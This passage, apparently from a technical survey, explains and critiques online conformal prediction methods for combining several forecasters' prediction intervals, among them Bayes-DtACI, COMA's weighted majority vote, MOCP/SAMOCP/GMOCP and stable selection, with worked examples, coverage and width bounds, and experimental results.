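Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, changed the update inside each run. ACI treats a near miss and a huge one alike. In their Bayes-DtACI, each run keeps a normal distribution over the radius, with mean ψ and a fixed standard deviation s, and replaces the miss indicator with

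Φ((needed radius − ψ) / s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With ψ = 10 and s = 1, a needed radius of 9.5 counts as 0.31 of a miss, 10.5 as 0.69 and 13 as almost a full miss. As s approaches zero, with the step size held constant, the rule becomes ordinary ACI. The weights again follow fixed share, with each run's expected pinball loss.

Jun and Ohn compared Bayes-DtACI with DtACI on simulated series of 6,000 rounds in which the scale of the errors changed every 1,500 rounds. Bayes-DtACI's cumulative coverage was closer to 90% when the errors had heavy tails, and the difference was smaller with normal errors. They plotted both methods' radii but gave no average widths, so they did not quantify any increase in width that came with the better coverage. Their coverage theorem applies to a radius drawn at random from the combined distribution, but the experiments used that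 distribution's mean. As with DtACI, exact long-run coverage requires the learning rate and the shared part to shrink to zero.

### The forecaster stays the same

In the bicycle data, interval width depended far more on the forecaster than on the calibration method. With DtACI, the mean width was 881 trips for a random walk with drift, 577 for exponential smoothing and 334 for the neural network, and coverage was between 89% and 90% for all three. For any one forecaster, the widths from DtACI, AgACI and Conformal PID differed by at most about 7%.

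The best forecaster can also change from one dataset to another. With SAOCP, ARIMA gave the narrowest intervals on M4's daily series and the widest on its hourly series, where a model based on boosted trees did best. None of these methods can use such differences, because all the runs they weight start from the same prediction. If that prediction is off by 20, a run that adds and subtracts a radius needs an interval at least 40 wide to contain the outcome, even if another forecaster is off by only 2.

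## Voting on several forecasters' intervals with weights from past widths

Conformal online model aggregation (COMA) merges different forecasters' prediction intervals by weighted majority vote. AdaHedge sets the weights, using past interval widths as the losses. Gasparin and Ramdas released a first version in March 2024 and revised it in October 2025. Giovanni Cherubin had used an equal-weight vote to merge conformal prediction sets in 2019, so the new element was updating the weights over time. Misses do not affect the weights, because COMA relies on the individual forecasters for coverage.

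### One round of voting

In the earlier example, forecasters A, B and C gave the intervals [10, 24], [13, 20] and [19, 40]. Suppose the total widths of their intervals over all earlier rounds are 200, 205 and 216, and η is currently 0.05. The Hedge formula then gives them weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. For each possible outcome, COMA adds up the weights of the forecasters whose intervals contain it.

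| Values | Forecasters that include them | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 13 | A | 0.45 |
| 13 to 19 | A and B | 0.80 |
| 19 to 20 | A, B and C | 1.00 |
| 20 to 24 | A and C | 0.65 |
| 24 to 40 | C | 0.20 |

The vote keeps the values with more than half of the weight, which gives [13, 24].

After the round, COMA adds the new widths of 14, 7 and 21 to the totals, which become 214, 212 and 237. AdaHedge lowers η slightly, to 0.049. B now has the largest weight, 0.45, and A has 0.41. B's narrow interval therefore affects the weights only from the next round. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* criticises COMA for this delay. Its own method, AdaCOMA, starts from COMA's weights and adjusts them to the current widths.

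Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, prove a coverage guarantee for the weighted vote, but it requires weights chosen before anyone sees the intervals, which is a reason to ignore the current widths.

### Why miscoverage can double

The vote misses the outcome when forecasters with at least half of the total weight miss it. Let the missed weight be the combined weight of the forecasters that miss in a given round. If the missed weight reaches ½ in 30% of rounds, its average is at least 0.15. In general, by Markov's inequality,

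chance that the vote misses ≤ 2 × average missed weight.

If the weights are fixed and each forecaster misses at most a share α of outcomes, the forecasters that miss hold at most α of the total weight on average. The vote therefore misses at most 2α of outcomes. With 90% intervals, the vote is guaranteed to cover only 80% of outcomes.

The actual loss of coverage depends on how often the forecasters miss in the same rounds. Suppose three forecasters have equal weights, and in 15% of rounds exactly two of them miss, with each pair equally likely. Each forecaster then misses in 10% of rounds, but the vote misses in 15%. This is the worst case for three forecasters with that miss rate, and the worst case approaches 20% as the number of forecasters grows. If the three miss independently, the vote misses in 2.8% of rounds, and if they always miss together, it misses in 10%.

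COMA's weights are not fixed, so the bound needs another term:

chance that the vote misses ≤ 2α + 2 × (sum over forecasters of the covariance between weight and misses).

A forecaster's covariance is positive if the forecaster tends to miss when its weight is high. Gasparin and Ramdas assume that the sum of these covariances is zero or negative, which brings the limit back to 2α. If the assumption fails, the guarantee weakens gradually as the sum grows.

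Weights based on width could violate this assumption, since an interval can be narrow because its forecaster is overconfident. Suppose forecaster A issues narrow intervals in summer that cover 80% of outcomes and wide ones in winter that cover all of them, while B does the reverse. Both have 90% coverage over the year, but a combiner that always gave full weight to the forecaster with narrower intervals would have only 80%. The sum of the covariances in this example is 0.1.

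The limit of 2α also holds if each forecaster's chance of missing, given everything that has happened so far, is at most α. In the May 2024 version, Gasparin and Ramdas wrote that conformal prediction meets this condition when the data are independent and identically distributed, but this is not true in general. Coverage is 90% only on average over all possible samples of past errors. If the past errors happen to be unusually small, the next interval covers less than 90% of new cases. The 2025 theorem relies on the covariance assumption instead. Gasparin and Ramdas say this assumption is hard to verify in theory, so they check it in their experiments.

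When almost all the weight is on one forecaster, the missed weight is close to either 0 or 1. The chance that it reaches ½ is then about equal to its average, so the factor of 2 disappears. AdaHedge often concentrates the weight this way, which helps explain why coverage in the experiments below is near 90% rather than 80%.

### Why the width can double

The second guarantee concerns width, and its factor of 2 also comes from the threshold of one half. Every value in the voted set has more than half of the weight behind it. Adding up the weights over all possible values gives the weighted average of the forecasters' widths. Therefore

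width of the voted set ≤ 2 × weighted average width.

In the example, the weighted average width is 13, so the limit is 26, while the voted interval has a width of 11. The weighted average is also the hedge loss from the theory of AdaHedge. Summing over all rounds and applying AdaHedge's regret bound gives

total width ≤ 2 × (total width of the best forecaster) + 2 × (AdaHedge's regret bound).

With five forecasters, 1,000 rounds and widths that never differ by more than 1 within a round, the second term is about 89, or 0.09 per round. The per-round amount becomes negligible in longer runs, but the factor of 2 in the first term remains.

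COMA can come close to this limit with two forecasters. Whenever their weights differ, the vote returns the heavier forecaster's interval, so COMA behaves like follow-the-leader for any η. If we use the losses from the earlier sequence where follow-the-leader did badly as widths, COMA's total width is about 1,000, while each forecaster's is about 500.

In any single round, however, the voted set is no wider than the widest of the forecasters' intervals. For any two values in the set, the intervals containing each one have more than half of the total weight, so at least one interval must contain both.

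Raising the threshold tightens the width limit but loosens the miscoverage limit. If a value needs more than a share τ of the weight to be included, the miscoverage limit is α/(1 − τ) and the width limit is 1/τ times the weighted average. A threshold of 0.75 would reduce the width factor to 1.33 but raise the miscoverage limit to 4α. With a threshold below one half, the result can be wider than every interval that went into it.

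### A random threshold

COMA can optionally narrow the result by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 in each round and keeping only the values whose weight is above (1 + u)/2. In the example, this gives [13, 24] if u is below 0.3, [13, 20] if u is between 0.3 and 0.6, and [19, 20] if u is above 0.6. The average width is 5.8, compared with 11 without this step.

The set is never larger than with the fixed threshold, and for the expected width, the factor of 2 falls to 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. The miscoverage limit is still 2α, but actual miscoverage can rise toward it, which is how the random threshold makes the set smaller. If forecasters with 30% of the weight miss the outcome, the set still covers it with the fixed threshold but misses it with probability 0.6 with the random one. In general, that probability is twice the missed weight, up to a maximum of 1.

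Drawing the threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would remove both factors of 2. Each value would then stay in the set with a probability equal to its weight, so the chance of a miss would equal the average missed weight, and the expected width would equal the weighted average width. In the example, the set would range from [19, 20] to [10, 40], depending on the draw.

Randomization also lets an analyst repeat the draw until they get an interval they like. Gasparin and Ramdas therefore recommend it for automated systems and suggest the fixed threshold when people are involved in the analysis.

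### Decentralized and centralized versions

When the data drift, COMA needs a method such as ACI to maintain coverage. It can apply the correction before or after the vote.

In the decentralized version, each forecaster corrects its own intervals after its own misses, and the combiner sees only the finished intervals. The forecasters can use ACI or quantile tracking, which adds γ × (miss − α) to the radius after each round. Quantile tracking never gives an infinite interval, so COMA can use the widths directly as losses. If every forecaster uses ACI and the combiner uses the fixed threshold, then for α up to ½

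share of misses over T rounds ≤ 2α + 2 × (1 − α + γ)/(γT).

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, as long as the observed covariances between the weights and the misses sum to zero or less. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 23.6%.

The centralized version works as follows:

1. All forecasters issue intervals at a common working value α(t).
2. COMA takes the weighted vote.
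3. After the outcome, ACI raises or lowers α(t), depending on whether the voted set covered it.
4. AdaHedge updates the weights from a bounded function of the widths.

ACI's guarantee now applies to the voted set, so with the same settings the limit on the miss rate after 10,000 rounds is 11.8% instead of 23.6%. The covariance assumption is no longer needed. In their slides *Conformal online model aggregation (COMA)*, Ramdas and Gasparin call the two versions uncoordinated and coordinated, with long-run coverage of 1 − 2α and 1 − α, respectively.

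The centralized version requires more cooperation, since every forecaster must be able to issue an interval at whatever level the combiner requests. It also no longer controls the individual forecasters' coverage. If the voted set covers too many outcomes, α(t) rises, and each forecaster's own intervals may then miss more than 10% of the time.

The forecasters have to share α(t) rather than the radius. If they shared a radius, all their intervals would have the same width, and the weights would never change.

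### Results when one forecaster is best

On data without drift, COMA mostly finds the best forecaster and stays with it. Gasparin and Ramdas predicted the logarithm of nightly Airbnb prices in New York over 75 rounds, with one test apartment per round and a 95% target. With AdaHedge, nearly all the weight moved to the random forest after a few rounds.

With four regression models as the forecasters, COMA's intervals had an average width of 1.665, so the upper price was about 5.3 times the lower one. Adding a neural network increased the average width to 1.670. The average width was 1.738 for conformal prediction around the average of the five models' predictions, and 2.229 for the union of their intervals. COMA's intervals covered 73 of the 75 prices, and the union covered 74.

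Similar comparisons covered five smaller datasets, with two groups of six models each. COMA with AdaHedge gave smaller sets than the averaged model in nine of the ten cases. It also had lower coverage in nine of the ten, although never below 89%, so part of the reduction in width came from covering fewer outcomes.

### Results on drifting data

The main test with drift used ELEC2, this time to predict how much electricity moved between New South Wales and Victoria. The three forecasters were all linear models. One used current prices and demand, another used the last two values of the transfer, and the third used those two values and one of the prices. Each corrected its intervals by quantile tracking.

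A second test used hourly air quality data from a site in Beijing. A random forest, two neural networks and a linear classifier predicted which of five classes the particle concentration would fall into. The target was 90% in both tests.

| Method | ELEC2: total width | Coverage | Air quality: total labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 787 | 90.2% | 1,962 | 89.5% |
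| Worst single forecaster | 1,289 | 90.0% | 2,414 | 89.4% |
| Vote, equal weights | 808 | 90.5% | 2,016 | 89.1% |
| Vote, AdaHedge | 788 | 90.0% | 1,964 | 89.6% |
| Vote, AdaHedge, random threshold | 780 | 89.7% | 1,959 | 89.5% |
| Vote, η = 0.01 | 790 | 90.1% | 1,967 | 89.6% |
| Vote, η = 0.01, random threshold | 746 | 88.9% | 1,945 | 89.0% |

AdaHedge almost matched the best single forecaster on both datasets, without anyone having to know in advance which one was best. Its sets were 2% to 3% smaller than those from equal weights.

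Voting with equal weights provided most of the protection against bad forecasters. On ELEC2, the three forecasters' total widths average 961, which is also the total from averaging their endpoints with equal weights. The equal-weight vote reduced this to 808, and AdaHedge's weights reduced it by only another 20. The pattern was the same on the air quality data, where the equal-weight vote reduced the average of 2,250 labels to 2,016 and AdaHedge's weights reduced it further to 1,964.

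On ELEC2, a small fixed η with a random threshold gave the lowest total width, 5% below AdaHedge with a fixed threshold, but coverage fell from 90.0% to 88.9%. If the errors were normally distributed, the lower coverage alone would make the intervals about 3% narrower. Early in the run, local coverage was closer to 80%. During part of the run, the two best forecasters had similar weights that added up to almost 1, so the random threshold often returned the intersection of their intervals. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, this happens in 80% of rounds.

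The sum of the covariances between weights and misses never exceeded 0.02 on ELEC2 or 0.012 on the air quality data. The assumption that this sum is at most zero therefore held only approximately, but a sum of 0.02 would raise the miscoverage limit from 20% to just 24%.

On ELEC2, the centralized version with AdaHedge had an average width of 0.230, compared with 0.238 when ACI corrected a single model that averaged the three predictions. It output the whole real line in 0.9% of rounds, compared with 1.6% for the averaged model. Local coverage stayed around 90% for both.

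Gasparin and Ramdas also predicted Google's daily opening share price from 2006 to 2014, using six autoregressive models with one to six days of past prices. AdaHedge's weights alternated between the two-day and four-day models, and local coverage stayed near 90%. They reported no total widths, so the test shows that the weights can move between forecasters but not how much that helps.

### When two models take turns being best

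Gasparin and Ramdas describe COMA as well suited to drifting data in their published abstract of August 2026. One of their simulations tests this with two models, and which one is better changes between blocks of rounds. The outcome is twice one of two random inputs, plus noise, and the input that determines it switches with each new block. One model uses only the first input and the other only the second, and both are refit every round on the last 100 observations. The first three blocks last 50 rounds each, and the remaining 13 last 100 each.

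COMA switched to the better model only around the middle of each block. Its miscoverage averaged 11.3% over 1,000 repetitions, compared with 10.1% and 10.2% for the two models. This is likely because COMA still followed the previously better model at the start of a block, when that model's errors had just grown and its intervals had not yet widened. The correlation between weights and errors reached 0.167 in one repetition. If this value is the sum of covariances in the bound, it raises the miscoverage limit from 20% to 53%.

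The cumulative totals determine the timing. With two forecasters and a fixed threshold, COMA always chooses the one with the smaller total width. Suppose for simplicity that the better forecaster's intervals are always one unit narrower. The table shows the first forecaster's lead, which is how much smaller its total width is than the second's.

| Rounds | Better model | First model's lead, start to end | Model that COMA chooses |
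|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | first | 0 to 50 | first |
| 50–100 | second | 50 to 0 | first |
| 100–150 | first | 0 to 50 | first |
| 150–250 | second | 50 to −50 | first until round 200, then second |
| 250–350 | first | −50 to 50 | second until round 300, then first |

The last two rows then repeat until the end. The early blocks are short, so neither model ever leads by more than 50, and a block of 100 rounds is just long enough to reverse the lead halfway through.

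By this simplified calculation, COMA chooses the better model in about 750 of the 1,450 rounds, about as many as if it always chose the second model. The switching visible in the weights may therefore have narrowed the intervals little, if at all. Gasparin and Ramdas reported no widths for this simulation.

We can infer from the same calculation that other block lengths would make the delay longer, though no other lengths were tested. If every block, including the first, lasted 100 rounds, the first model's lead would repeatedly rise to 100 and fall back to 0. COMA would then choose the first model throughout, even in the blocks where the second was better.

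A single long block could permanently stop COMA from choosing the second model. If the block that starts in round 250 lasted 500 rounds instead of 100, the first model would end it with a lead of 450, and later blocks of 100 rounds would only move that lead between 350 and 450.

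## Choosing among forecasters with restarted learners

Restarted learners could avoid COMA's delay, but SAOCP uses them only to calibrate a single forecaster. In *Multi-model Ensemble Conformal Prediction in Dynamic Environments*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2024) used them to choose among several forecasters. Their forecasters are image classifiers that output sets of possible labels, so width here means the number of labels in a set. They first built MOCP, which weights forecasters by cumulative loss, and then SAMOCP, which runs many copies of MOCP started at different times.

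### MOCP: one working value per forecaster

Each classifier gives every label a score, which is higher the worse the label fits the picture. Its label set contains the labels whose scores are below a percentile of the scores that past true labels received. MOCP keeps a separate working value for each forecaster to set this percentile. A round goes as follows:

1. MOCP picks one forecaster at random, with the Hedge weights as probabilities, and issues that forecaster's label set.
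2. After the true label arrives, MOCP gives each forecaster the same pinball loss that DtACI gives its runs, and updates the Hedge weights.
3. It updates each working value by SF-OGD. The first step has size γ, and later ones are smaller.

This loss works for comparing step sizes, but it depends little on the size of different forecasters' sets. It is computed from β, the largest working value that would have covered the true label, and β reflects only how that label's score ranks among the same forecaster's past scores. On stable data, β is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whether the classifier is accurate or guessing. At a working value of 0.1, both classifiers have an expected loss of 0.045, although one may need to include five of 100 labels in its sets and the other 90. The loss can separate forecasters only when the data shift and some forecasters' scores change more than others'.

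For K forecasters and a suitable η, Hajihashemi and Shen prove that

regret ≤ √T × [(1 + 2γ)²/(2γ) + γ/(2α) + ln K + (1 + γ)²].

The bound limits the total excess loss relative to the best forecaster at its best fixed working value. With four forecasters, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, as in the main experiments, the bound is 14.8 × √T. After 8,550 rounds, this is an average of 0.16 per round, more than three times the typical loss.

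### SAMOCP: a new learner every round

SAMOCP adds a second layer:

1. A new learner starts, which is a copy of MOCP with equal weights on the forecasters. All its working values start at the level used in the previous round. Its lifetime follows SAOCP's rule, with the same multiplier g.
2. The second layer picks one living learner at random, in proportion to the second-layer weights, and that learner picks a forecaster.
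3. After the outcome, every living learner updates its weights and working values as MOCP does.
4. The second layer multiplies each learner's weight by exp(η × (chosen learner's loss − learner's own loss)).

Each learner's η is σ/√lifetime, up to a maximum that the user sets, and this is also its starting weight in the second layer. With g = 1, the first five rounds look like this:

| Round | Lifetime of the new learner | Learners alive | Past rounds they have used |
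|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 | learner 2: round 2; learner 3: none |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 4 and 5 | learner 4: round 4; learner 5: none |

Suppose there are two forecasters, A and B, and learner 4 starts both at a working value of 0.10. In round 4, β is 0.04 for A and 0.30 for B. A's set therefore misses the label and has a loss of 0.054, while B's set covers it and has a loss of 0.020. With η = 0.9, learner 4 then gives B a weight of 0.508, lowers A's working value to 0.05 and raises B's to 0.15. Learner 5 starts with equal weights and a working value of 0.10 for both forecasters. The second layer gives each learner half of the weight, because learner 4 was the only active learner in round 4 and there was no other learner to compare it with.

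The minus sign in front of η in the published formula for step 4 is almost certainly a misprint. It would reduce the weight of learners that did better than the chosen one. For example, a learner whose loss was 0.02 lower than the chosen one's would have its weight fall by 1.8% instead of rising by 1.8%. Hajihashemi (2025), in *Multi-model Online Conformal Prediction*, repeats the formula but explains that learners with lower losses should keep higher weights. The proof of the regret bound also relies on weights that fall as a learner's own loss rises.

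The experiments used g = 8, so learners run longer and overlap more. If the data shift in round 501, 32 learners are active in round 550, and 18 of them started after the shift. A single MOCP would still be using 500 rounds from before the shift and 49 from after it.

SAMOCP's design lets short-lived learners change their weights faster than long-lived ones, but the chosen settings largely removed this difference. With σ = 140 and a maximum η of 0.9, every learner that started before round 4,096 had the same η, and only two learners in a run of 8,550 rounds had a lower one. Much of the reaction to a shift therefore probably came from old learners dropping out.

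### Guarantees for regret and coverage

SAMOCP is strongly adaptive. On any stretch of τ rounds within a run of T rounds,

regret ≤ (A + B × ln T) × √τ,

where A and B are constants. The comparison is with the best forecaster and working value for that stretch. But one term in the proof grows with σ², and at σ = 140 it exceeds 21,000. Since the loss is always below 1 per round, the bound is uninformative for every stretch in the experiments. It also concerns the pinball loss of working values, so it would not limit the size of the label sets even with small constants.

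Hajihashemi and Shen also bound the regret against a choice that changes every round. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound grows like T^(2/3) × V^(1/3), where V is the largest change in any loss between consecutive rounds, summed over all rounds. Losses vary even on stable data, so V and the bound both normally grow in proportion to T.

The coverage guarantee is conditional. For any c between ½ and 1, the coverage error is at most of the order

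T^(1/2 − c) + T^(c − 1) × Z,

where Z measures how much the weights and the scale of the SF-OGD steps change within blocks of T^c rounds. The error vanishes if Z grows more slowly than T^(1−c), the number of blocks. (The paper's simplified version has reversed signs in the exponent and would grow with T.) With constant Z and c = ¾, the error would shrink like T^(−1/4).

Restarting makes this condition hard to meet, because the weights would have to change less and less within a block, yet every long block replaces all the learners that last 8 or 16 rounds. The theorem also assumes that the learner and forecaster are chosen at random, while the experiments used the weighted average of all their working values. Neither the paper nor the thesis specifies which classifier's scores determine the label set when the values are averaged.

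### Results on corrupted images

The main experiments used CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C, which contain small images from 10 and 100 classes with artificial corruptions such as noise. The forecasters were four neural networks: DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. In the gradual test, on CIFAR-100C, the severity of the corruption rose or fell by one level every 500 images, staying between 0 and 5. In the sudden test, on CIFAR-10C, the severity alternated between 0 and 5. The target was 90% coverage.

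Hajihashemi and Shen also built a multi-model version of SAOCP for the comparison. Like SAMOCP, it restarts learners that each contain all four networks, but it sets weights with a rule similar to SAOCP's. The single-network results below are for DenseNet-121, since no other network gave smaller sets with any of these methods. The MOCP results come from the paper's appendix.

| Method | Gradual: coverage | Labels | Sudden: coverage | Labels |
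|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOCP | 88.2% | 5.43 | 88.4% | 1.24 |
| MOCP | 89.8% | 5.85 | 90.0% | 1.29 |
| Multi-model SAOCP | 85.9% | 6.61 | 86.8% | 1.45 |
| DtACI, DenseNet | 89.6% | 5.77 | 89.6% | 1.30 |
| SAOCP, DenseNet | 88.9% | 5.80 | 88.8% | 1.41 |
| SF-OGD, DenseNet | 90.0% | 6.04 | 90.0% | 1.46 |

Comparing SAMOCP with MOCP shows the effect of restarting. SAMOCP's sets were 7% smaller than MOCP's in the gradual test and 4% smaller in the sudden one, but its coverage was 1.6 percentage points lower in both.

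The lower coverage could account for the whole difference in the gradual test. MOCP includes about 26 more labels than SAMOCP for each additional picture it covers. On a single network, SF-OGD also covers more pictures than SAOCP, and it includes between 20 and 33 more labels for each additional picture, depending on the network. These comparisons are rough because the methods differ in more than coverage, but they provide no evidence that restarting improved the choice of network.

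Restarting may itself lower coverage. SF-OGD divides each step by the size of the steps so far, so a new learner's first hit changes the working value as much as a first miss would. With γ = 0.05, a learner that starts at 0.10 and has seven hits in a row reaches 0.30, a level meant for 70% coverage. In line with this, when g was lowered from 32 to 8 in the gradual test, SAOCP's coverage on DenseNet fell from 88.9% to 87.3% and its sets grew from 5.80 to 6.12 labels.

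By choosing among networks, MOCP produced sets about as small as DtACI's on DenseNet, without anyone having to know in advance that DenseNet was best. In both tests, MOCP's sets were 8% smaller than DtACI's average across the four networks. The results do not show a gain from switching networks as the corruption changed, since DenseNet alone did about as well.

Multi-model SAOCP had larger sets than SAMOCP despite lower coverage, and it did worse than SAOCP with only DenseNet. So restarting learners that contain several networks is not enough, and the rule for the weights matters a lot.

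Hajihashemi and Shen also measured regret over stretches of 100 rounds. In the gradual test, average regret per round was 0.0009 for SAMOCP and 0.0011 to 0.0012 for DtACI on the four networks. They did not report MOCP's regret, so this measure cannot be used to isolate the effect of restarting either. SAMOCP took about four times as long to run as DtACI on one network. By round 8,550, SAMOCP has 48 active learners, each with four working values to update.

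Two further datasets were too hard for the networks to make informative predictions. On synthetic pictures with 20 classes and two networks, SAMOCP's prediction sets averaged 17.54 labels and covered 87.9% of outcomes. Randomly chosen sets would have to contain 17.58 labels on average for the same coverage. On TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, SAMOCP's sets averaged 171.6 labels, compared with 175.5 for random sets with the same coverage.

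### Pruning weak forecasters with a graph

MOCP updates every forecaster in every round, which is slow when there are many, and it can still pick a bad one. In January 2026, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Enhanced Multi-model Online Conformal Prediction*, presented a method that considers only a few forecasters at a time. They call it GMOCP, and they had already described it at greater length in *Graph-Structured Feedback Multimodel Ensemble Online Conformal Prediction* (2025). It has no restarts. A round goes as follows:

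1. GMOCP forms J groups. For each group it draws a forecaster N times, mostly in proportion to the weights but with some uniform exploration. Repeats are possible, so a group has at most N different members.
2. It picks one group, with a probability proportional to the total weight of its members.
3. It picks one member of that group in proportion to the weights and issues that forecaster's label set.
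4. After the outcome, it updates the weights and working values of the group's members only.

GMOCP links groups to forecasters in a bipartite graph. It draws a new graph in every round, so a forecaster that drops out can return.

A forecaster that GMOCP rarely examines would rarely lose weight, so GMOCP divides each observed loss by the probability that the forecaster was in the chosen group. If that probability is 20%, each observed loss is multiplied by five.

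The published formula for this probability is exact for one group but not for several, because it ignores that groups with higher-weight members are more likely to be chosen. Suppose forecasters A and B have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and GMOCP draws two groups of one forecaster each, without exploration. The chosen group then contains B in 2.8% of rounds, but the formula gives 10%. As a result, B's losses count for only 28% of their true size on average, which slows the removal of a weak forecaster.

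The January 2026 experiments compared GMOCP with MOCP but not with SAMOCP. They used eight networks, six well trained and two poorly trained. The table also includes the number of labels that random choice would need for the same coverage.

| Data | Method | Coverage | Labels | Labels if random | Run time relative to MOCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 20 classes | MOCP | 89.9% | 18.00 | 17.98 | 100% |
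| | GMOCP, N = 1, J = 1 | 89.2% | 17.88 | 17.85 | 44% |
| | GMOCP, N = 5, J = 2 | 89.7% | 17.97 | 17.95 | 66% |
| TinyImageNet-C, 200 classes | MOCP | 89.6% | 170.6 | 179.2 | 100% |
| | GMOCP, N = 1, J = 1 | 87.9% | 165.7 | 175.8 | 67% |
| | GMOCP, N = 3, J = 1 | 88.9% | 167.7 | 177.8 | 79% |

The time saving is clear, but the improvement in set size is not. On the synthetic data, GMOCP's sets are smaller only because its coverage is lower. On TinyImageNet-C, MOCP's sets were 4.8% smaller than random sets with the same coverage, and GMOCP's were 5.7% to 5.8% smaller in the two settings shown.

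The saving also reduces adaptivity. With N = 1 and J = 1, GMOCP uses only the chosen forecaster's loss, and Daniely and colleagues proved that strong adaptivity is impossible with so little information.

The 2025 paper gives GMOCP a coverage guarantee without SAMOCP's smoothness condition, and a regret bound that grows like T^(3/4). Its bound on the coverage error shrinks like T^(−1/4), ignoring a logarithmic factor. The error can't exceed 1, but one term in the bound is about 7,900 for eight forecasters and 6,000 rounds. The two theorems also need different learning rates at 6,000 rounds, about 0.0015 for coverage and about 0.013 for regret, while the experiments used 0.5.

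The same paper tests a variant, EGMOCP, whose weights depend on 0.95 times the rescaled pinball loss plus 0.05 times the number of labels in the prediction set. Hajihashemi and Shen added set size because the pinball losses can be nearly equal when most forecasters cover the true label. The tests below used CIFAR-100C and included COMA with a random threshold. One pool had the eight networks described above, and the other had four network designs, each at three levels of training. The ranges cover different values of N and J.

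| Method | 8 networks, sudden shifts: labels | Coverage | 12 networks, gradual shifts: labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCP | 12.6 | 89.7% | 27.3 | 90.0% |
| GMOCP | 10.7–12.1 | 89.0–89.7% | 21.9–25.4 | 88.9–89.8% |
| EGMOCP | 6.2–7.0 | 89.0–89.5% | 7.0–11.8 | 89.0–90.0% |
| COMA | 8.4 | 90.0% | 7.1 | 90.0% |

MOCP's loss worked poorly with weak forecasters. With 12 networks, MOCP's sets were almost four times as large as COMA's at the same coverage. Pruning removed only a small part of the excess, and adding set size to the loss removed far more. The combined loss mostly measures set size, because two extra labels add 0.10 to it, while pinball losses at a working value of 0.1 lie between 0 and 0.09 before rescaling.

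EGMOCP divides the pinball loss by the probability of examining a forecaster, but it does not do the same for set size. A forecaster that it examines often therefore accumulates a larger total penalty than an equally good one that it examines rarely. This may explain why EGMOCP needed large groups when many networks were weak. With 12 networks, its average set size fell from 10.9 labels with N = 1 and J = 1 to 7.0 with N = 9 and J = 4. At the second setting, its sets were slightly smaller than COMA's, but its coverage was 0.4 points lower and it took 59% longer to run.

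## Adding the current interval widths to history-based weights

Fixed share, discounting and restarted learners change how much old rounds count. But they still set the weights before the current intervals arrive, so they need at least a few rounds of evidence to react to a change. Pointwise selection also uses the current intervals, moving weight towards forecasters whose intervals are narrow, even if those forecasters have poor records.

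When the best forecaster depends on the current case, the current widths provide information that history-based weights cannot, however quickly old rounds are discounted. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Mahmoud Hegazy, Liviu Aolaritei, Michael Jordan and Aymeric Dieuleveut, NeurIPS 2025) gives an example. The input X is uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome is |X| plus noise. One forecaster predicts X and the other predicts −X, so the first is accurate for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. The inputs come in random order, so the last round gives no information about which forecaster will do better in the next. But each forecaster's intervals widen where its errors tend to be large, so the current widths show which one to use. At the same guaranteed coverage of 95%, relying on either forecaster alone gave intervals about 30% wider on average than selecting between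 them.

### Why taking the narrowest interval breaks coverage

Hegazy and colleagues also give an example in which always taking the narrowest interval never covers the outcome. In every round, one of K forecasters, chosen at random, issues the empty set, and all the others issue the whole range of possible outcomes. With ten forecasters, each one misses in 10% of rounds on average, which meets a 90% coverage target. But a combiner that takes the narrowest interval picks the empty set every time.

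If the forecasters miss independently, the damage is smaller but still large. If each of the ten issued the empty set with probability 0.1, the narrowest interval would miss in 65% of rounds.

The problem can also occur without empty sets. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) gives an example with a neural network that can stop at any of L layers and output a label set. The true label is always 1. Each layer outputs only the wrong label in a fraction α of cases, with no overlap between layers, and both labels in all other cases. Stopping at the first layer that outputs a single label gives a miss rate of Lα, or 50% for five layers with 90% coverage each.

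The narrowest interval can miss only when at least one forecaster misses, so Kα is also the upper limit on its miss rate. The miss rate reached this limit, 20%, in the earlier example of two forecasters who were overconfident in opposite seasons.

If the data are exchangeable, calibrating after the selection can restore coverage. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Localized conformal model selection*, point out that choosing the shortest interval only for the new case treats it differently from the past cases, which breaks the symmetry that conformal prediction relies on. Their method applies the same selection rule to every past case and sets the level by how often the selected intervals would have covered the true values. In a simulation with five smoothing models, this gave intervals 30% to 32% shorter than the best single model when the noise was low, and 8% to 9% shorter when the noise's standard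 deviation was three times as large. In a second simulation, the intervals were about 20% shorter at low noise, but this gain disappeared at the higher noise level. Under drift, past cases no longer represent the new one, so this correction does not carry over to the online problem.

### Stable selection

Hegazy and colleagues instead limit how far the choice may follow the current widths. Their combiner picks one forecaster at random. The probabilities p(k) may depend on the current widths, but they have to stay close to prior weights b(k) that do not:

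p(k) ≤ exp(ε) × b(k) + s(k), where no s(k) is negative and they sum to at most τ.

The stability parameter ε limits the factor by which selection can raise a forecaster's probability. The parameter τ is a small extra probability that the rule can give to any forecaster, whatever its prior weight.

The coverage guarantee follows almost directly. The chance of a miss is the total probability on forecasters that miss in that round. Replacing each p(k) by its limit splits this into two parts. The first is exp(ε) times the prior weight on forecasters that miss, which averages at most α if the prior weights are fixed and each forecaster misses at most a share α of outcomes. The second is at most τ. Therefore

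miscoverage ≤ α × exp(ε) + τ.

The example with one empty set per round reaches the limit exactly. With ten forecasters, equal prior weights, ε = ln 2 and τ = 0, the combiner picks the empty set with probability 0.2, which equals the limit of 20%. In simulations with independent forecasters, coverage came almost exactly to the limit, especially when K was large. When K is large, the share of forecasters issuing the empty set is always close to their individual miss rate, and each forecaster issuing it gets exp(ε) times its prior weight.

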